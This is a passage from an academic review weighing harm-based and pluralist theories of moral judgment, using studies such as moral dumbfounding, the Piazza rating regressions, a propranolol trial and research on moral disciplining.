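| Ratings of many acts | Perceived harm predicts wrongness for every kind of act, and other concerns add little | Loyalty, authority and purity help to predict wrongness even when perceived harm is held constant | Harm and wrongness go together |
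| Acts designed to hurt no one | People who condemn them see a victim at once, and condemn less if they become convinced that there is none | Some people condemn first, look for a victim afterwards, and keep condemning when they cannot find one | People who condemn the act mention harm |
| Harm compared with purity | Differences disappear when the acts are equally severe and equally strange | Some differences remain, for example in the part played by intention or disgust | Ratings of harm and purity overlap |
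| Questionnaires | Political and cultural differences follow differences in what people see as harmful | Several concerns can be told apart, and groups differ in how much weight they give each | Liberals and conservatives score differently |
| Ethnographies | Taboos come with beliefs about whom or what they protect | The same few concerns recur in unrelated societies, sometimes with no victim | Moral rules vary between cultures |
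| Giving people time to think | Reasoning weakens the impression of harm in supposedly harmless acts, and condemnation should weaken with it | Reasoning mostly defends the first reaction, though it sometimes changes it | First reactions are fast |

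## Rating studies of harm and wrongness

To compare the two theories, researchers can ask people to rate how wrong and how harmful various acts are, and see whether the ratings correlate. They generally do, as both theories predict. Researchers disagree about how strong the correlation is, whether some other rating predicts wrongness just as well, and what people mean when they call something harmful.

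### Liberals and conservatives

Schein and Gray (2015) argued from seven studies that harm is central to moral judgment. In one, participants named a morally wrong act and then chose the word that best described it from "harmful", "unfair", "disloyal", "disobedient" and "gross". In another, they read short descriptions of harmful, unfair, disloyal, disobedient and impure acts and rated how immoral each was. Harm ranked above the other concerns, and Schein and Gray found few statistically significant differences between liberals and conservatives. They concluded that both groups judge acts by the same harm-based template.

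The studies were too small to show that liberals and conservatives judge alike. In their SPSP post, Haidt, Graham and Ditto note that the samples had between 79 and 111 people. Even if the smallest sample had split evenly between liberals and conservatives, each group would have had about 40 people. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of nearly two thirds of a standard deviation, but it will often miss smaller ones.

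Schein and Gray also split their participants oddly, counting everyone who did not identify as liberal, including moderates, as conservative. Haidt and his co-authors object that people choose the midpoint of a political scale for many reasons, such as being libertarian or having no interest in politics. Grouping them with conservatives would tend to shrink any real difference between the groups.

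Larger samples do show political differences. Piazza, Sousa and colleagues (2018), in *Which appraisals are foundational to moral judgment?*, asked three groups of 206 to 414 people to judge ten acts. In every group, the more conservative participants were, the more harshly they judged a woman who burned her country's flag in private, with correlations of .27 to .35. Most of the other significant correlations with politics were between .13 and .26. A study of 111 people would miss a correlation of .15 about two times in three.

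This is compatible with dyadic morality, which allows liberals and conservatives to condemn different acts so long as they see different victims. The theory's more important claim is that harm is central, and whether that holds depends on what researchers count as harm. Piazza and colleagues object that Schein and Gray scored murder, stealing and adultery as forms of harm, although all three are also typical injustices. Haidt and his co-authors say that fairness repeatedly appeared in the seven studies as a separate concern that harm could not explain.

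### What a correlation of .70 leaves unexplained

Proponents of dyadic morality also report that ratings of harm and wrongness correlate at .70 for purity scenarios. This correlation is high by the standards of psychology, even though pluralists think people condemn these acts for some reason other than harm.

The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one rating that goes with variation in the other. The square of .70 is .49, so differences in perceived harm account for about half of the differences in judged wrongness. Someone whose harm rating is one standard deviation above average will, on average, give a wrongness rating .7 standard deviations above average, but individual ratings will typically be about .7 standard deviations above or below that prediction.

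Some of the remaining half of the variation is noise, since people who answer the same question twice do not always give the same answer. If each rating had a reliability of .8, meaning that two rounds of the same question would correlate at .8, even a perfect relationship between harm and wrongness would produce a correlation of only .8. An observed .70 would then imply an underlying correlation of about .88, and harm would account for about three quarters of the variation. But some people use the top end of every scale, which raises the correlation for reasons unrelated to harm.

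A high correlation between ratings of harm and wrongness can also come entirely from a third rating. Suppose ratings of impurity correlated at .90 with wrongness and at .78 with harm. Harm would then correlate with wrongness at about .70 (.90 × .78) even if the two were connected only through impurity. Once we knew how impure someone thought an act was, her harm rating would not help us predict her wrongness rating. These figures are invented, and other invented figures could make harm explain the whole correlation between impurity and wrongness. To separate these possibilities, researchers have to collect several ratings of the same act and test how well each one predicts wrongness when the others are held constant.

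### Which came first

Even a perfect correlation between ratings of harm and wrongness would not show that people condemn acts because they see harm in them. Schein and Gray themselves expect that judging an act wrong also leads people to see harm in it, a process they call dyadic completion.

Two people could read about the man who burns his flag in his cellar and both rate the act six out of seven for wrongness and six for harm, but for different reasons. One condemns him because she thinks of the veterans he has insulted. The other condemns him at once, out of disgust at his disloyalty, and thinks of the veterans only when asked about harm. The first fits harm monism and the second fits moral foundations theory, but their ratings are identical. Pluralists who accept dyadic completion, in which judging an act wrong leads people to see harm in it, can therefore also accept the correlation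 of .70 between ratings of harm and wrongness.

Asking about harm before wrongness does not stop judgments of wrongness from influencing ratings of harm, since participants will have formed an opinion of the act while reading about it. Holding other ratings constant does not help either, because those ratings may also be effects of the judgment. Someone who thinks an act is wrong may be more willing to call it harmful, unfair, impure and disloyal, simply because all of these are ways of disapproving. The problem therefore affects pluralists who rely on ratings of impurity as much as monists who rely on ratings of harm. To show what causes a moral judgment, an experimenter has to change one of its supposed causes and see whether the judgment changes.

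In 2016 the psychologists Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin surveyed Americans and found that 64% opposed genetic modification of food. Of these opponents, 71% agreed that it should be prohibited whatever its risks and benefits, and the researchers called them absolutists. The absolutists were more disgusted than other people at the thought of eating genetically modified food, and disgust predicted support for legal restrictions even when the researchers held judgments of risk and benefit constant. The absolutists' opposition looks like a moral judgment that does not depend on harm.

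Gray and Schein reanalyzed the data and came to the opposite conclusion. They reported that, among the absolutists, perceived harm accounted for thirty times as much of the variation in moral judgment as disgust did. They also argued that the absolutism was hypothetical, because people had only predicted that no evidence about risk would change their minds.

The second argument is stronger. People are poor at predicting how they would respond to evidence, and someone who believes that the food is dangerous may find it hard to imagine its being safe. The figure of thirty is less impressive than it sounds, because variation explained is a squared quantity. Explaining thirty times as much variation corresponds to a relationship about five and a half times as strong, which is still a large gap. But if disgust at the food leads people to believe that it is dangerous, perceived harm will be the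 stronger predictor because it is closer to the final judgment, even though disgust started the process. Dyadic theorists would call this step from disgust to perceived harm completion. To show whether absolutists meant what they said, an experiment would have to persuade them that the food was safe and then ask them again.

### Harm and injustice

Piazza and colleagues argue against harm monism by pointing out that people often approve of acts that hurt somebody, such as jailing criminals, fighting a war in self-defence, or putting animals through painful tests to develop a vaccine. This argument doesn't depend on cases about flags or taboos. On what Piazza, Sousa and their collaborators call the deflationary view, people condemn a harmful act when they also think it unjust, meaning that whoever did it failed to weigh everyone's interests fairly. The typical case is a selfish act, such as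 theft.

They also think earlier studies measured harm badly. Words such as "harmful" and "cruel" suggest that the suffering was undeserved, so a participant who calls an act harmful may already be calling it wrong. They therefore measured harm with two plainer statements, that the act "caused someone pain" and that it "negatively affected the wellbeing of someone". They measured injustice by asking how unjust, unfair, selfish and dishonest the act was, and added ratings of impurity, disrespect for authority and disloyalty to a group.

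In Piazza and colleagues' first study, 155 Americans described something wrong that they had recently witnessed or heard about. The most common topics were stealing, killing and rudeness. Participants' ratings of the act's injustice predicted how wrong they thought it was (standardized coefficient .48), and so did their ratings of its harm (.29). Each coefficient is the number of standard deviations by which wrongness rises when that rating rises by one standard deviation and the other ratings are held constant. None of the other three ratings added significantly to the prediction. The researchers acknowledge that this study gave little support to pluralism, though they note that people seldom witness incest or treason and so had little chance to describe them.

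Their other three studies therefore used ten ready-made acts, two for each of the original five moral foundations. The acts included kicking a dog in the head, hiring only people of one's own race, cursing one's parents, and burning a flag in private. The two purity scenarios were a woman who cooks and eats her dog after it has died naturally, and a woman who has consensual sex with her adult brother, using contraception. The questions for the two American samples differed only in saying "wrong" or "morally wrong" and in a small change to the answer format. The third sample was Greek students.

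The table shows how many points the wrongness rating, on a scale of one to seven, rose for each extra point on another rating when the remaining ratings were held constant.

| Rating | 206 Americans, "wrong" | 251 Americans, "morally wrong" | 414 Greek students, "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injustice | .47 | .45 | .54 |
| Impurity | .39 | .32 | .29 |
| Harm | .16 | .13 | .10 |
| Disrespect for authority | .04 (not significant) | .00 (not significant) | .15 |
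| Disloyalty | .02 (not significant) | −.02 (not significant) | −.02 (not significant) |

Harm ratings predicted wrongness least in the scenarios that matter most for testing harm monism. For the incest scenario, the coefficient for impurity was between .42 and .66 across the three samples, and the coefficient for harm was never distinguishable from zero. Results for the dead dog scenario were much the same. Harm did not help explain condemnation of the flag burner either. In one American sample, people who thought she had caused more pain judged her slightly less harshly, other things being equal. This is probably a statistical artifact, because ratings of the flag burner were so strongly correlated that the regression could not separate their effects cleanly.

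Writing for SPSP, Piazza and Sousa conclude that harm-based monism is "clearly incorrect", but they also think their results fit moral foundations theory poorly. Disloyalty added almost nothing overall, and disrespect for authority mattered across the ten acts only in Greece. Impurity ratings helped predict condemnation of several acts that have nothing to do with purity, such as declining to help a friend move house.

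A harm theorist has several replies.

The simplest reply from harm theorists is that Piazza and colleagues defined harm too narrowly. Both of their statements refer to harm to "someone", and a nation, a soul or the memory of a dog is not obviously someone. The theory of dyadic morality covers perceived harm of every kind, so a participant who thought that incest damages the family or corrupts the soul might have rated it low for pain but still condemned it as harmful in the dyadic sense. But this reply again invites the complaint that harm theorists stretch the word "harm".

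Injustice may also have predicted wrongness well partly because "unjust" is close in meaning to "wrong". When a reviewer raised this, Piazza and colleagues dropped the word and ran the analyses again. Harm became a slightly stronger predictor in all three samples, but injustice still predicted wrongness better than harm did, and in the two American samples impurity predicted it better than either. Piazza and colleagues also argue that people use "unjust" and "wrong" differently, since Greek students rated the incest scenario 4.94 for wrongness but only 2.78 for "unjust". This answers the objection about "unjust", but "unfair", "selfish" and "dishonest" also express disapproval. "Caused someone pain" is closer to a plain description, and a dentist could agree to it without admitting to doing anything wrong. The scenarios also stated motives, such as that the woman kicks the dog because she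 doesn't like it, which makes selfishness easy to see.

Most importantly, this sort of analysis can miss a cause that everybody shares. If every participant agrees that kicking a dog hurts it, ratings of harm will barely vary, so they can't explain why some people condemn the act more than others. The dog's pain might still be why they all condemn it. The results are therefore better evidence about why people disagree about an act than about why they treat it as a moral matter at all, which is largely what dyadic morality is about.

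Even so, the purity results are hard for monists to explain away completely. Participants disagreed a good deal about incest, and how impure they thought it was predicted their verdicts much better than how harmful they thought it was. Dyadic completion should have linked condemnation to perceived harm here, but the researchers found no link beyond what the other ratings explained. Because they only measured the ratings and did not manipulate them, they do not claim to have shown that a sense of impurity causes the condemnation.

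### Harms that people do not condemn

Edward Royzman and Samuel Borislow went further in 2022, arguing that no formula connects harm with wrongness. They collected what they called wrongless harms, such as a boxer who hits his opponent to win a competition, and a woman who breaks up with her boyfriend because she wants more time for her career. In each case the protagonist knowingly hurts someone and puts his or her own interests first. Participants agreed that the protagonist did this but denied that the act was wrong. Royzman and Borislow concluded that moral judgments are "far too capricious, complex, conflicting, and context-dependent" to reduce to a template.

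Their main target was dyadic morality. Its proponents can reply that their revised theory requires more than harm, including a norm violation. Boxers are supposed to hit each other, so the boxer violates no norm and the theory does not predict condemnation. That seems right, but it moves much of the explanation from harm to norms. Nearly everything that distinguishes a legal punch from an illegal one is in the rules of boxing, and someone who knew only about agents, patients and suffering couldn't tell them apart.

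Royzman and Borislow also meant their cases to count against the deflationary view, which they took to be that people condemn harm when it is selfish. Kürthy and Sousa (2024), in *The deflationary model of harm and moral wrongdoing*, reply that the view is about injustice, and that nobody had asked participants whether the boxer was unjust. They put Royzman and Borislow's scenarios to 301 Americans and added that question. The correlation between calling an act unjust and calling it wrong was between .54 and .85 in five of the six scenarios, and .42 for the break-up. Almost everyone agreed the protagonists had put their own interests first, but more than half of those who agreed said this wasn't selfish. Kürthy and Sousa infer that people use "selfish" in two senses, one of which implies unfairness to others.

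Since these were still only correlations, the researchers rewrote four of the scenarios so that each had a fair and an unfair version, and gave 888 new participants one version each. In the unfair versions, a boxer wins with an illegal punch, and a woman leaves her boyfriend without explanation although he has always been considerate. An experienced chess player tricks a naive one into a game for an easy win, and an employer lets two exceptionally hard-working people go to become slightly more profitable. Participants were much more likely to condemn the unfair version than the fair one in the boxing, chess and dating scenarios, and somewhat more likely in the employer scenario.

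This is better evidence than ratings alone, because the experimenters changed the story and people's judgments changed with it. But they may have changed more than injustice. Being left without a word probably hurts more than being left with an explanation, and losing a job one has worked exceptionally hard at may hurt more than losing another. Kürthy and Sousa asked whether the protagonist could foresee the distress, but not how severe it was, so a dyadic theorist could say that the unfair versions contained more harm. The illegal punch also breaks a rule. Kürthy and Sousa raise the possibility that "unjust harm" is simply part of what people mean by "morally wrong", in which case the experiment would be evidence about vocabulary more than about the causes of moral judgment.

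A minority of participants called an act unjust but not wrong. This answer was most common for a trolley scenario in which someone dies undeservedly, where 12% gave it. Kürthy and Sousa suggest that these participants thought the outcome was unjust but did not think the person who caused it had acted unjustly. Kürthy and Sousa therefore revise their claim, proposing that people condemn a harmful act when they see the agent as unjust in causing the harm.

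Royzman and Borislow (2023) were not persuaded. They maintain that "wrongless injustice" is a fact that needs explaining, and that their own account, the Database of Exemplars, explains it and fits everything Kürthy and Sousa found. On this account, people judge by drawing on a store of examples rather than applying one general pattern. A weakness of the account is that a large enough store of examples could fit almost any set of judgments. The disagreement still matters for whether human values have a simple source. A short rule might reproduce people's judgments if they apply a sense of fairness both to boxers who hit and to lovers who leave, but no short rule will if they learn separately that each is allowed.

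Kürthy and Sousa think that several psychological mechanisms deal with injustice, such as those for sharing, punishment and fair procedure, and they allow for moral concerns unrelated to it. They therefore do not offer injustice as a new monism.

### Different victims

Recent work from Gray's side has moved away from claiming that liberals and conservatives judge alike. In twelve studies, Womick and colleagues measure people's beliefs about who is especially vulnerable, which they call assumptions of vulnerability. They sort possible victims into four clusters: the Environment; the Othered, such as immigrants and transgender people; the Powerful, such as police officers and chief executives; and the Divine. Liberals see the Environment and the Othered as more vulnerable than conservatives do, and the Powerful and the Divine as less vulnerable.

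According to *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality* (Dolan, 2026), a press account of the studies, 932 people rated the vulnerability of three targets from each cluster, and 1,832 religious Americans later did the same with similar results. People at both political extremes ranked the clusters in the same order, agreeing, for example, that immigrants were more vulnerable than chief executives, but they disagreed about how much the clusters differed. Daniela Goya-Tocchetto, one of the researchers, says in a University at Buffalo news item (2026) that liberals tend to see some groups as very vulnerable and others as not vulnerable, while conservatives think everyone is "pretty equally at risk".

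These assumptions were highly stable over a week in a sample of 920 people. They also appeared in a reaction-time task in which 278 people saw a word, such as the name of a group, and then quickly guessed whether an unfamiliar symbol stood for something vulnerable. When 186 people chose which of two charities should receive real money, they tended to favour the one that served those they saw as vulnerable.

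The study most relevant to the dispute between monists and pluralists compared the two theories directly. Womick and colleagues asked 484 people for their positions on eight political issues, such as transgender rights and the regulation of health insurance, and measured both their assumptions of vulnerability and their moral foundations. The assumptions of vulnerability explained some differences of opinion that the foundations did not. On issues to do with the environment and marginalized groups, the assumptions predicted opinions much better than the foundations did. Womick and colleagues write in the abstract that, across their studies, assumptions of vulnerability explain the link between ideology and moral judgment "usually better than moral foundations".

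The result did not always hold, and the comparison was uneven. Someone's view of how vulnerable transgender people are is close to their view of transgender rights, whereas a moral foundations questionnaire asks about care or loyalty in general. Psychologists have long known that specific attitudes predict specific opinions better than general ones do. A fairer comparison would use equally specific questions for both, such as how disloyal it is to burn a particular flag and how vulnerable that flag is. Assumptions of vulnerability also improved on predictions from the foundations alone, but monists need to show that the foundations add nothing once those assumptions are taken into account.

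The wording of these ratings raises the same doubt as the word "harmful" did, because participants rated how vulnerable each target was to mistreatment as well as to harm. A devout person who says that God is vulnerable to mistreatment may mean that God can suffer, or only that people can treat God with disrespect. Pluralists classify disrespect for the sacred as a violation of purity.

Womick and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether seeing someone as vulnerable changes moral judgments. They gave 506 people a story about a wealthy executive who refuses to give money to a homeless person. Some first wrote about how the homeless person might be vulnerable, others wrote about how the executive might be, and a control group only read the story. Those who had written about the homeless person judged the refusal more wrong, and those who had written about the executive judged it less wrong.

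So perceived vulnerability can cause condemnation, and the correlations in the other studies probably don't come from dyadic completion alone. But refusing to help a homeless person falls under care, where moral foundations theory also predicts that the victim's vulnerability matters. A story about flag burning or blasphemy would have been a better test of monism.

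## Experiments on wrongs said to be harmless

Harm monism is false if some people condemn acts that they sincerely believe hurt nobody. To find out whether such people exist, psychologists have written stories about acts that offend readers but are designed to hurt no one. They call these acts harmless wrongs if people condemn them. Much of the argument over these experiments is about whether participants believe the acts are harmless.

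### Flags, dogs and chickens

For *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993), Haidt, Koller and Dias interviewed 360 adults and children of high and low social class in Philadelphia and in two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre and Recife. In one story, a woman cuts up an old flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags. In others, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it, and a brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. Adults also heard about a man who buys a dead chicken, has sex with it, and cooks and eats it. The interviewers asked whether each act was wrong, whether it hurt anyone, whether seeing it would bother the participant, and whether somebody should stop or punish it.

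Students at elite universities mostly treated these acts as matters of custom or personal taste, while most other participants, especially in Brazil, treated them as moral wrongs. In these other groups, people's emotional reactions to an act predicted their judgments better than how harmful they thought it was did.

Many participants did see harm, though, and proponents of dyadic morality cite the same data against Haidt, noting that 59% named a victim of the incest. In his 2012 book *The Righteous Mind*, Haidt reports that participants heard one of the supposedly harmless stories 1,620 times in total and said that the act harmed somebody 38% of the time. He thinks they made these victims up. People usually condemned the act at once, he reports, but took a while to think of a victim, and some of the harms were far-fetched, such as the rags clogging the toilet. He also left out everyone who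 had seen harm and compared the groups again. If perceived harm explained why some groups condemned the acts more than others, the differences should have shrunk, but they grew.

That comparison is the study's best evidence against harm monism, because the remaining participants could have named a victim and didn't. But a yes-or-no question about whether anyone is hurt is a crude measure. Someone may answer no because nobody in the story suffers, and still feel that the woman has damaged her country. A participant who perceives only a little harm may also answer no. The 59% figure isn't decisive evidence for harm monism either. It shows that people often see victims of incest, but harm monism is true only if the other 41% don't condemn it.

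### Julie and Mark

The best-known harmless wrong comes from *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000). In the story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister travelling in France during their college vacation, decide to have sex. She is on the pill and he uses a condom. They enjoy it, never do it again, keep it secret, and feel closer as a result. An interviewer asked 30 students whether this was wrong and argued against any reasons they gave. If a student mentioned birth defects, for example, the interviewer pointed out that the siblings had used two kinds of contraception.

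Only 20% of the students said that what Julie and Mark did was all right. In another story, a woman who works in a pathology laboratory eats a piece of a human corpse, and 13% said that was all right. Many students ran out of reasons and still would not change their minds, saying that they just knew it was wrong. Björklund and colleagues called this moral dumbfounding. Haidt took it as evidence that the judgment came from intuition and that people cited harm afterwards to justify it.

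This study was very small to base a theory on, and it appeared only as a report from Lund University's psychology department. Cillian McHugh noted in his doctoral thesis, *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), that it was the only direct evidence for dumbfounding.

In *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment*, Gray, MacCormack and colleagues argue that the students did have reasons. The students said that incest leads to deformed children and ruined relationships, but the experimenters disqualified these answers because they had written the story to be harmless. Gray and colleagues compare the students to people who know that flying is safer than driving and are still afraid to fly. Almost all real incest does harm, so a student might still perceive harm after losing the argument about Julie and Mark.

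Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, checked this by asking participants whether they believed the story. Participants tended not to accept, for instance, that sex would have no bad effect on the siblings' relationship. Royzman and colleagues also asked whether breaking a moral norm for pleasure is wrong even when nobody is harmed. After they excluded everyone who doubted that the act was harmless or thought such violations inherently wrong, almost no dumbfounding remained. In one study with 53 participants, they found only one person who was truly dumbfounded.

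Participants who doubted that the siblings' act was harmless had a reason for condemning it, and so did those who said that violating a norm is wrong even if nobody is harmed, so neither group was dumbfounded. This is a serious problem for the idea of dumbfounding, but it helps harm monists less than it seems to. The doubts about harmlessness fit dyadic morality well, but harm monists have to explain away the appeal to norms. The doubts may also have been an effect of condemnation, since a person who is sure that the siblings did wrong has a motive to suspect that the act will cause harm.

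In a 2017 paper, McHugh and his colleagues tried to reproduce dumbfounding by giving people several scenarios and counting how often they admitted having no reason for their judgment. The rate was 17% in interviews, 20% among students who did the task on a computer, and 16% in an online sample. In a later paper, they objected that Royzman's team had excluded too many people, because people can agree with a reason somebody else supplies without having based their judgment on it. When they excluded only people who had both mentioned a reason unprompted and agreed with it, they found dumbfounding again. So dumbfounding probably happens, but in a minority of cases.

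Even real dumbfounding would not refute harm monism. English speakers know that "the red big ball" sounds wrong and mostly cannot say why, although a rule about the order of adjectives explains it. The dyadic template could likewise work outside awareness.

Julie and Mark's story also leaves out the risk they took. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still done something wrong, because he couldn't have known that he would be lucky. Similarly, a participant may believe that the siblings are happy and still condemn them for risking their relationship. Dyadic theorists can count that as perceived harm, since people may see an act as dangerous even if nothing went wrong this time. To rule out this explanation, researchers would have to write a story in which the act could not have hurt anyone, which is difficult with incest.

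### Judging under time pressure

Haidt thought people needed time to invent victims. If he was right, people who have to answer quickly should see fewer of them. Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward tested this in 2014, using acts that seem wrong but cause no direct physical harm, such as masturbating to a picture of one's dead sister. *The uncensored truth about morality* (Schein, Goranson and Gray, 2015) reports that they found the opposite. Participants were especially likely to see harm when they had to answer quickly, which suggests that deliberation can weaken a first impression of harm.

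In another experiment in the series, participants who had read about harmless wrongs were more likely to see sadness in children's faces. Their other judgments about the children did not become more negative, so the stories had not just put them in a bad mood. According to Schein and colleagues, thinking about wrongdoing leads people specifically to perceive suffering.

These results are compatible with what Haidt saw in his interviews, because a participant could sense at once that somebody must be getting hurt and still struggle to say who. But they count against the view that harm is only an excuse people slowly make up afterwards.

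These experiments don't show that people perceive harm before they condemn an act. Gray, Schein and Ward describe their finding as "automatic dyadic completion from sin to suffering". If a reader condemns the act in half a second and infers a victim in the next half second, she will report a victim even under a strict time limit. A pluralist who accepts dyadic completion can explain the results just by adding that it is fast. Hurried participants may also have judged whether there was a victim by how bad the act felt, although the experiment with children's faces gives some reason to doubt this.

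Reaction times leave the same uncertainty. Schein and Gray found that the time people took to classify an act as immoral almost perfectly predicted the time they took to classify it as harmful. But both times should also depend on how familiar and clear-cut the act is, since people can classify murder quickly under either heading and will hesitate over something bizarre.

### A drug that calms the body

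Psychologists who think moral judgment comes from feeling often mean bodily feeling, such as nausea or a racing heart. In 2022 Gray and colleagues reported a trial that tried to separate these feelings from both perceived harm and the opinion that an act is gross. They gave 43 healthy young adults 40 milligrams of propranolol, a beta-blocker that dampens bodily arousal, and 47 others a placebo. Neither the participants nor the staff knew who had taken which. An hour later, a heart measurement confirmed that the drug was working, and about an hour after that the participants rated a series of acts.

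The analysis covered seven everyday wrongs, such as stealing from a neighbour and cheating in class, and three unusual purity violations: having sex with a corpse, rubbing feces on a Bible and eating a dog after it dies. Participants rated how immoral, gross and harmful each act was, and whether it had a victim. Gray and colleagues combined the harm and victim ratings into a measure of perceived harm. The table gives the standardized coefficients of perceived harm and grossness as joint predictors of immorality.

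| Acts | Pill | Perceived harm | Grossness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongs | Placebo | .34 | .20 |
| Everyday wrongs | Propranolol | .37 | .29 |
| Purity violations | Placebo | .24 | .74 |
| Purity violations | Propranolol | .37 | .47 |

Perceived harm predicted condemnation in every row of the table, as dyadic morality requires. For the purity violations, grossness predicted condemnation much better than perceived harm did among people on the placebo, and propranolol reduced the difference. (One passage in the paper gives .20 where the table has .47, but .47 fits the rest of the model.) Gray and colleagues conclude that people normally judge by perceived harm and rely more on their feelings when an act is so strange that its harmfulness is unclear. They see no need for a purity foundation to explain this.

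The evidence for the drug's effect is weak. It depends on an interaction with a p-value of .048, in a trial the researchers designed mainly to study stress, and they call their hypotheses about moral judgment partly exploratory. There were only three purity stories, so one unusual story could change the result. The measure of harm was also noisy, since answers to its two questions correlated at only about .3, and such noise tends to make harm look less important than it is.

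Gray and colleagues also report that propranolol had no direct effect on how immoral the acts seemed, and they use this to argue against the idea that gut feelings drive moral judgment. But the direct effect is estimated with grossness held constant, so it leaves out any influence a churning stomach has on condemnation by making an act seem gross. In a further analysis of the purity stories, propranolol did lower condemnation indirectly, by making the acts seem less gross. In an earlier experiment, people who took ginger, which reduces nausea, also judged some purity violations less harshly, though that study did not measure perceived harm.

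One result from the trial looks like evidence about whether harm or feeling comes first. In the purity stories, among people on the placebo, grossness predicted perceived harm (.52), but perceived harm barely predicted grossness (.04). In the everyday stories, perceived harm predicted grossness, but grossness did not predict perceived harm. Gray and colleagues describe feeling as "leading" in the first case and harm as "leading" in the second.

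Regression cannot establish this. In an ordinary regression that also includes the immorality rating, harm predicts grossness as reliably as grossness predicts harm, because both coefficients reflect the same correlation that remains after accounting for immorality. The coefficients differ in size only if one rating varies more than the other. If nearly everybody finds sex with a corpse extremely gross, for instance, small differences in grossness will go with large differences in harm. The model in the trial was more elaborate and may not behave exactly this way, but the gap between .52 and .04 probably reflects the spread of the ratings more than the order in which people make the judgments. Gray and colleagues say that their self-reports do not support strong causal claims.

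Their theory has also moved some way from monism, as it says that moral judgment relies jointly on perceived harm and on feelings about the act. To defend the claim that harm is central, they estimate that everyday wrongs make up 99% of moral life and compare the exceptions to penguins, which do not stop us from saying that birds fly. Perceived harm may be enough to predict most moral judgments, but if it is their single source, it should also explain the exceptions.

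### Pleasure and self-control

Many real moral codes condemn things that seem harmless and are not disgusting, such as dancing, drinking, gluttony and frequent sex between spouses. Medieval Christian writers thought it sinful to eat too eagerly or to crave food that was too tasty. Disgust explains this poorly, since tasty food is nearly the opposite of disgusting.

Fitouchi, André and Baumard (2022) propose in *Moral disciplining* that people condemn these pleasures because they seem to threaten cooperation. Cooperating often means giving up something now for a benefit later. Keeping one's temper, staying faithful to a spouse and doing one's share of the work all take self-control. People also believe that drink and overindulgence weaken self-control, and that fasting, prayer and hard work strengthen it. So they see a glutton as becoming less able to resist cheating others, and condemn him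 through the same mental mechanisms they use to condemn cheats. The theory doesn't require gluttony to have this effect, only that people think it does.

Moral disciplining would explain why such different prohibitions tend to occur together in traditions from Hinduism to Victorian Christianity. Fitouchi and colleagues cite experiments with more than 6,000 people in India, the United States, Australia and England. Participants who read about someone breaking a norm of hard work tended to wrongly remember that the person had also broken a norm of sexual restraint.

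*Harmless bodily pleasures are moralized because they are perceived as reducing self-control* (Fitouchi and Nettle, 2025) reports five pre-registered experiments testing the theory, with more than 3,000 participants. In the first, described in the online tutorial *A new dataset*, about 400 people read about a man called Max who had recently become either lazier and greedier or less so, then answered four questions about how cooperative he was likely to be. They expected Max to be more likely to cheat after he became more indulgent. Two further experiments that included sex and alcohol gave similar results. In all three, participants' belief that indulgence weakens self-control statistically accounted for the effect. In the fourth, participants thought that relaxing a village's rules on sex, food and alcohol would reduce cooperation there, although they viewed enforcing strict prohibitions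 even more negatively.

Participants may only have been judging what kind of person indulges. Someone who dislikes gluttons may expect a glutton to cheat. The last experiment addresses this by describing a scientific study in which researchers make one group consume more bodily pleasures and compare it with a psychologically similar group. The people in the first group had not chosen to indulge, so their indulgence revealed nothing about their characters. Participants still expected them to lose self-control and to cheat more than the other group.

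These experiments are good evidence that people hold the belief the theory needs. They are weaker evidence that this belief makes people condemn pleasure, because Fitouchi and Nettle report only an association between the two. They did not persuade some participants that drinking leaves self-control intact and then see whether they condemned it less. In a commentary on the original theory, Giner-Sorolla and Myers (2022) agree that people sometimes value self-denial as a sign of cooperativeness, but think people really care about whether a person follows the group's goals.

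Moral disciplining also applies only to some supposedly harmless wrongs. Fitouchi and colleagues exclude acts of physical contamination, which include many of the strange cases that psychologists invent, so the theory isn't meant to explain why people object to eating a dead pet. It still rivals both dyadic morality and moral foundations theory. Like dyadic morality, it traces a supposedly separate concern with purity to a more general concern, but that concern is with cooperation and fair dealing. A harm theorist could reply that people the glutton might later harm are still victims. That would make the dyad very loose, because nobody can say who these people are or whether there will ever be any.

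This kind of theory is encouraging for anyone who hopes that human values have a simple source, because it derives a long list of prohibitions from one concern and a few beliefs about willpower. It also predicts that people would drop many of the prohibitions if they came to think those beliefs were false.

### Is harm the cause or an afterthought?

None of these designs shows whether perceived harm causes people to condemn a harmless wrong or follows from the condemnation. In the 1993 interviews and the propranolol trial, researchers measured perceived harm without changing it. The time limit in the 2014 experiments changed how much harm people reported but not what they had to judge. The interviewer in the dumbfounding study came closest, since he tried to argue students out of seeing harm. But Royzman and colleagues found that such arguments leave many people unconvinced, so students who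 kept condemning Julie and Mark may still have seen harm.

Excluding unconvinced participants afterwards, as Royzman and colleagues did, does not solve the problem, because people who accept that an act is harmless may be those who minded it least to begin with. A better experiment would randomly assign people to read either convincing evidence that the act is safe or something irrelevant, check that the evidence lowered perceived harm, and compare how harshly the two groups judge the act, without excluding anyone. If the evidence halved perceived harm but left condemnation unchanged, harm monists would find the result hard to explain. If condemnation fell in proportion to perceived harm, pluralists would have to explain why concerns about purity or loyalty had not sustained it.

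Even that experiment would have a weakness, because evidence that Julie and Mark are safe and happy may also make them more likeable or make incest seem more normal. Either effect could soften judgments without changing perceived harm. Researchers would need several kinds of evidence with different side effects. They would also need to question the participants again months later, because dyadic theorists expect condemnation without a perceived victim to fade.

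## Experiments comparing harm with purity

Researchers can test whether people judge impure acts by the same rules as harmful ones without settling whether people see a victim in them. If people excuse someone who unknowingly poisons a guest but not someone who unknowingly commits incest, two different processes may be producing the judgments. Pluralists count differences like this among their best evidence. The evidence is good only if the stories about harm and impurity are otherwise alike, and psychologists have argued for more than a decade about whether they are.

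### Accidental poisoning and accidental incest

In *When ignorance is no excuse*, Young and Saxe (2011) gave each participant one short story in which somebody did something either on purpose or by accident. In the harm stories, the person poisoned a co-worker or set off somebody's allergy. In the purity stories, the person slept with a parent or sibling, ate dog meat or drank urine. In the accidental versions, the person didn't know a crucial fact, for example that a stranger from a party was a long-lost sibling. Participants rated how wrong the act was from 1 to 7.

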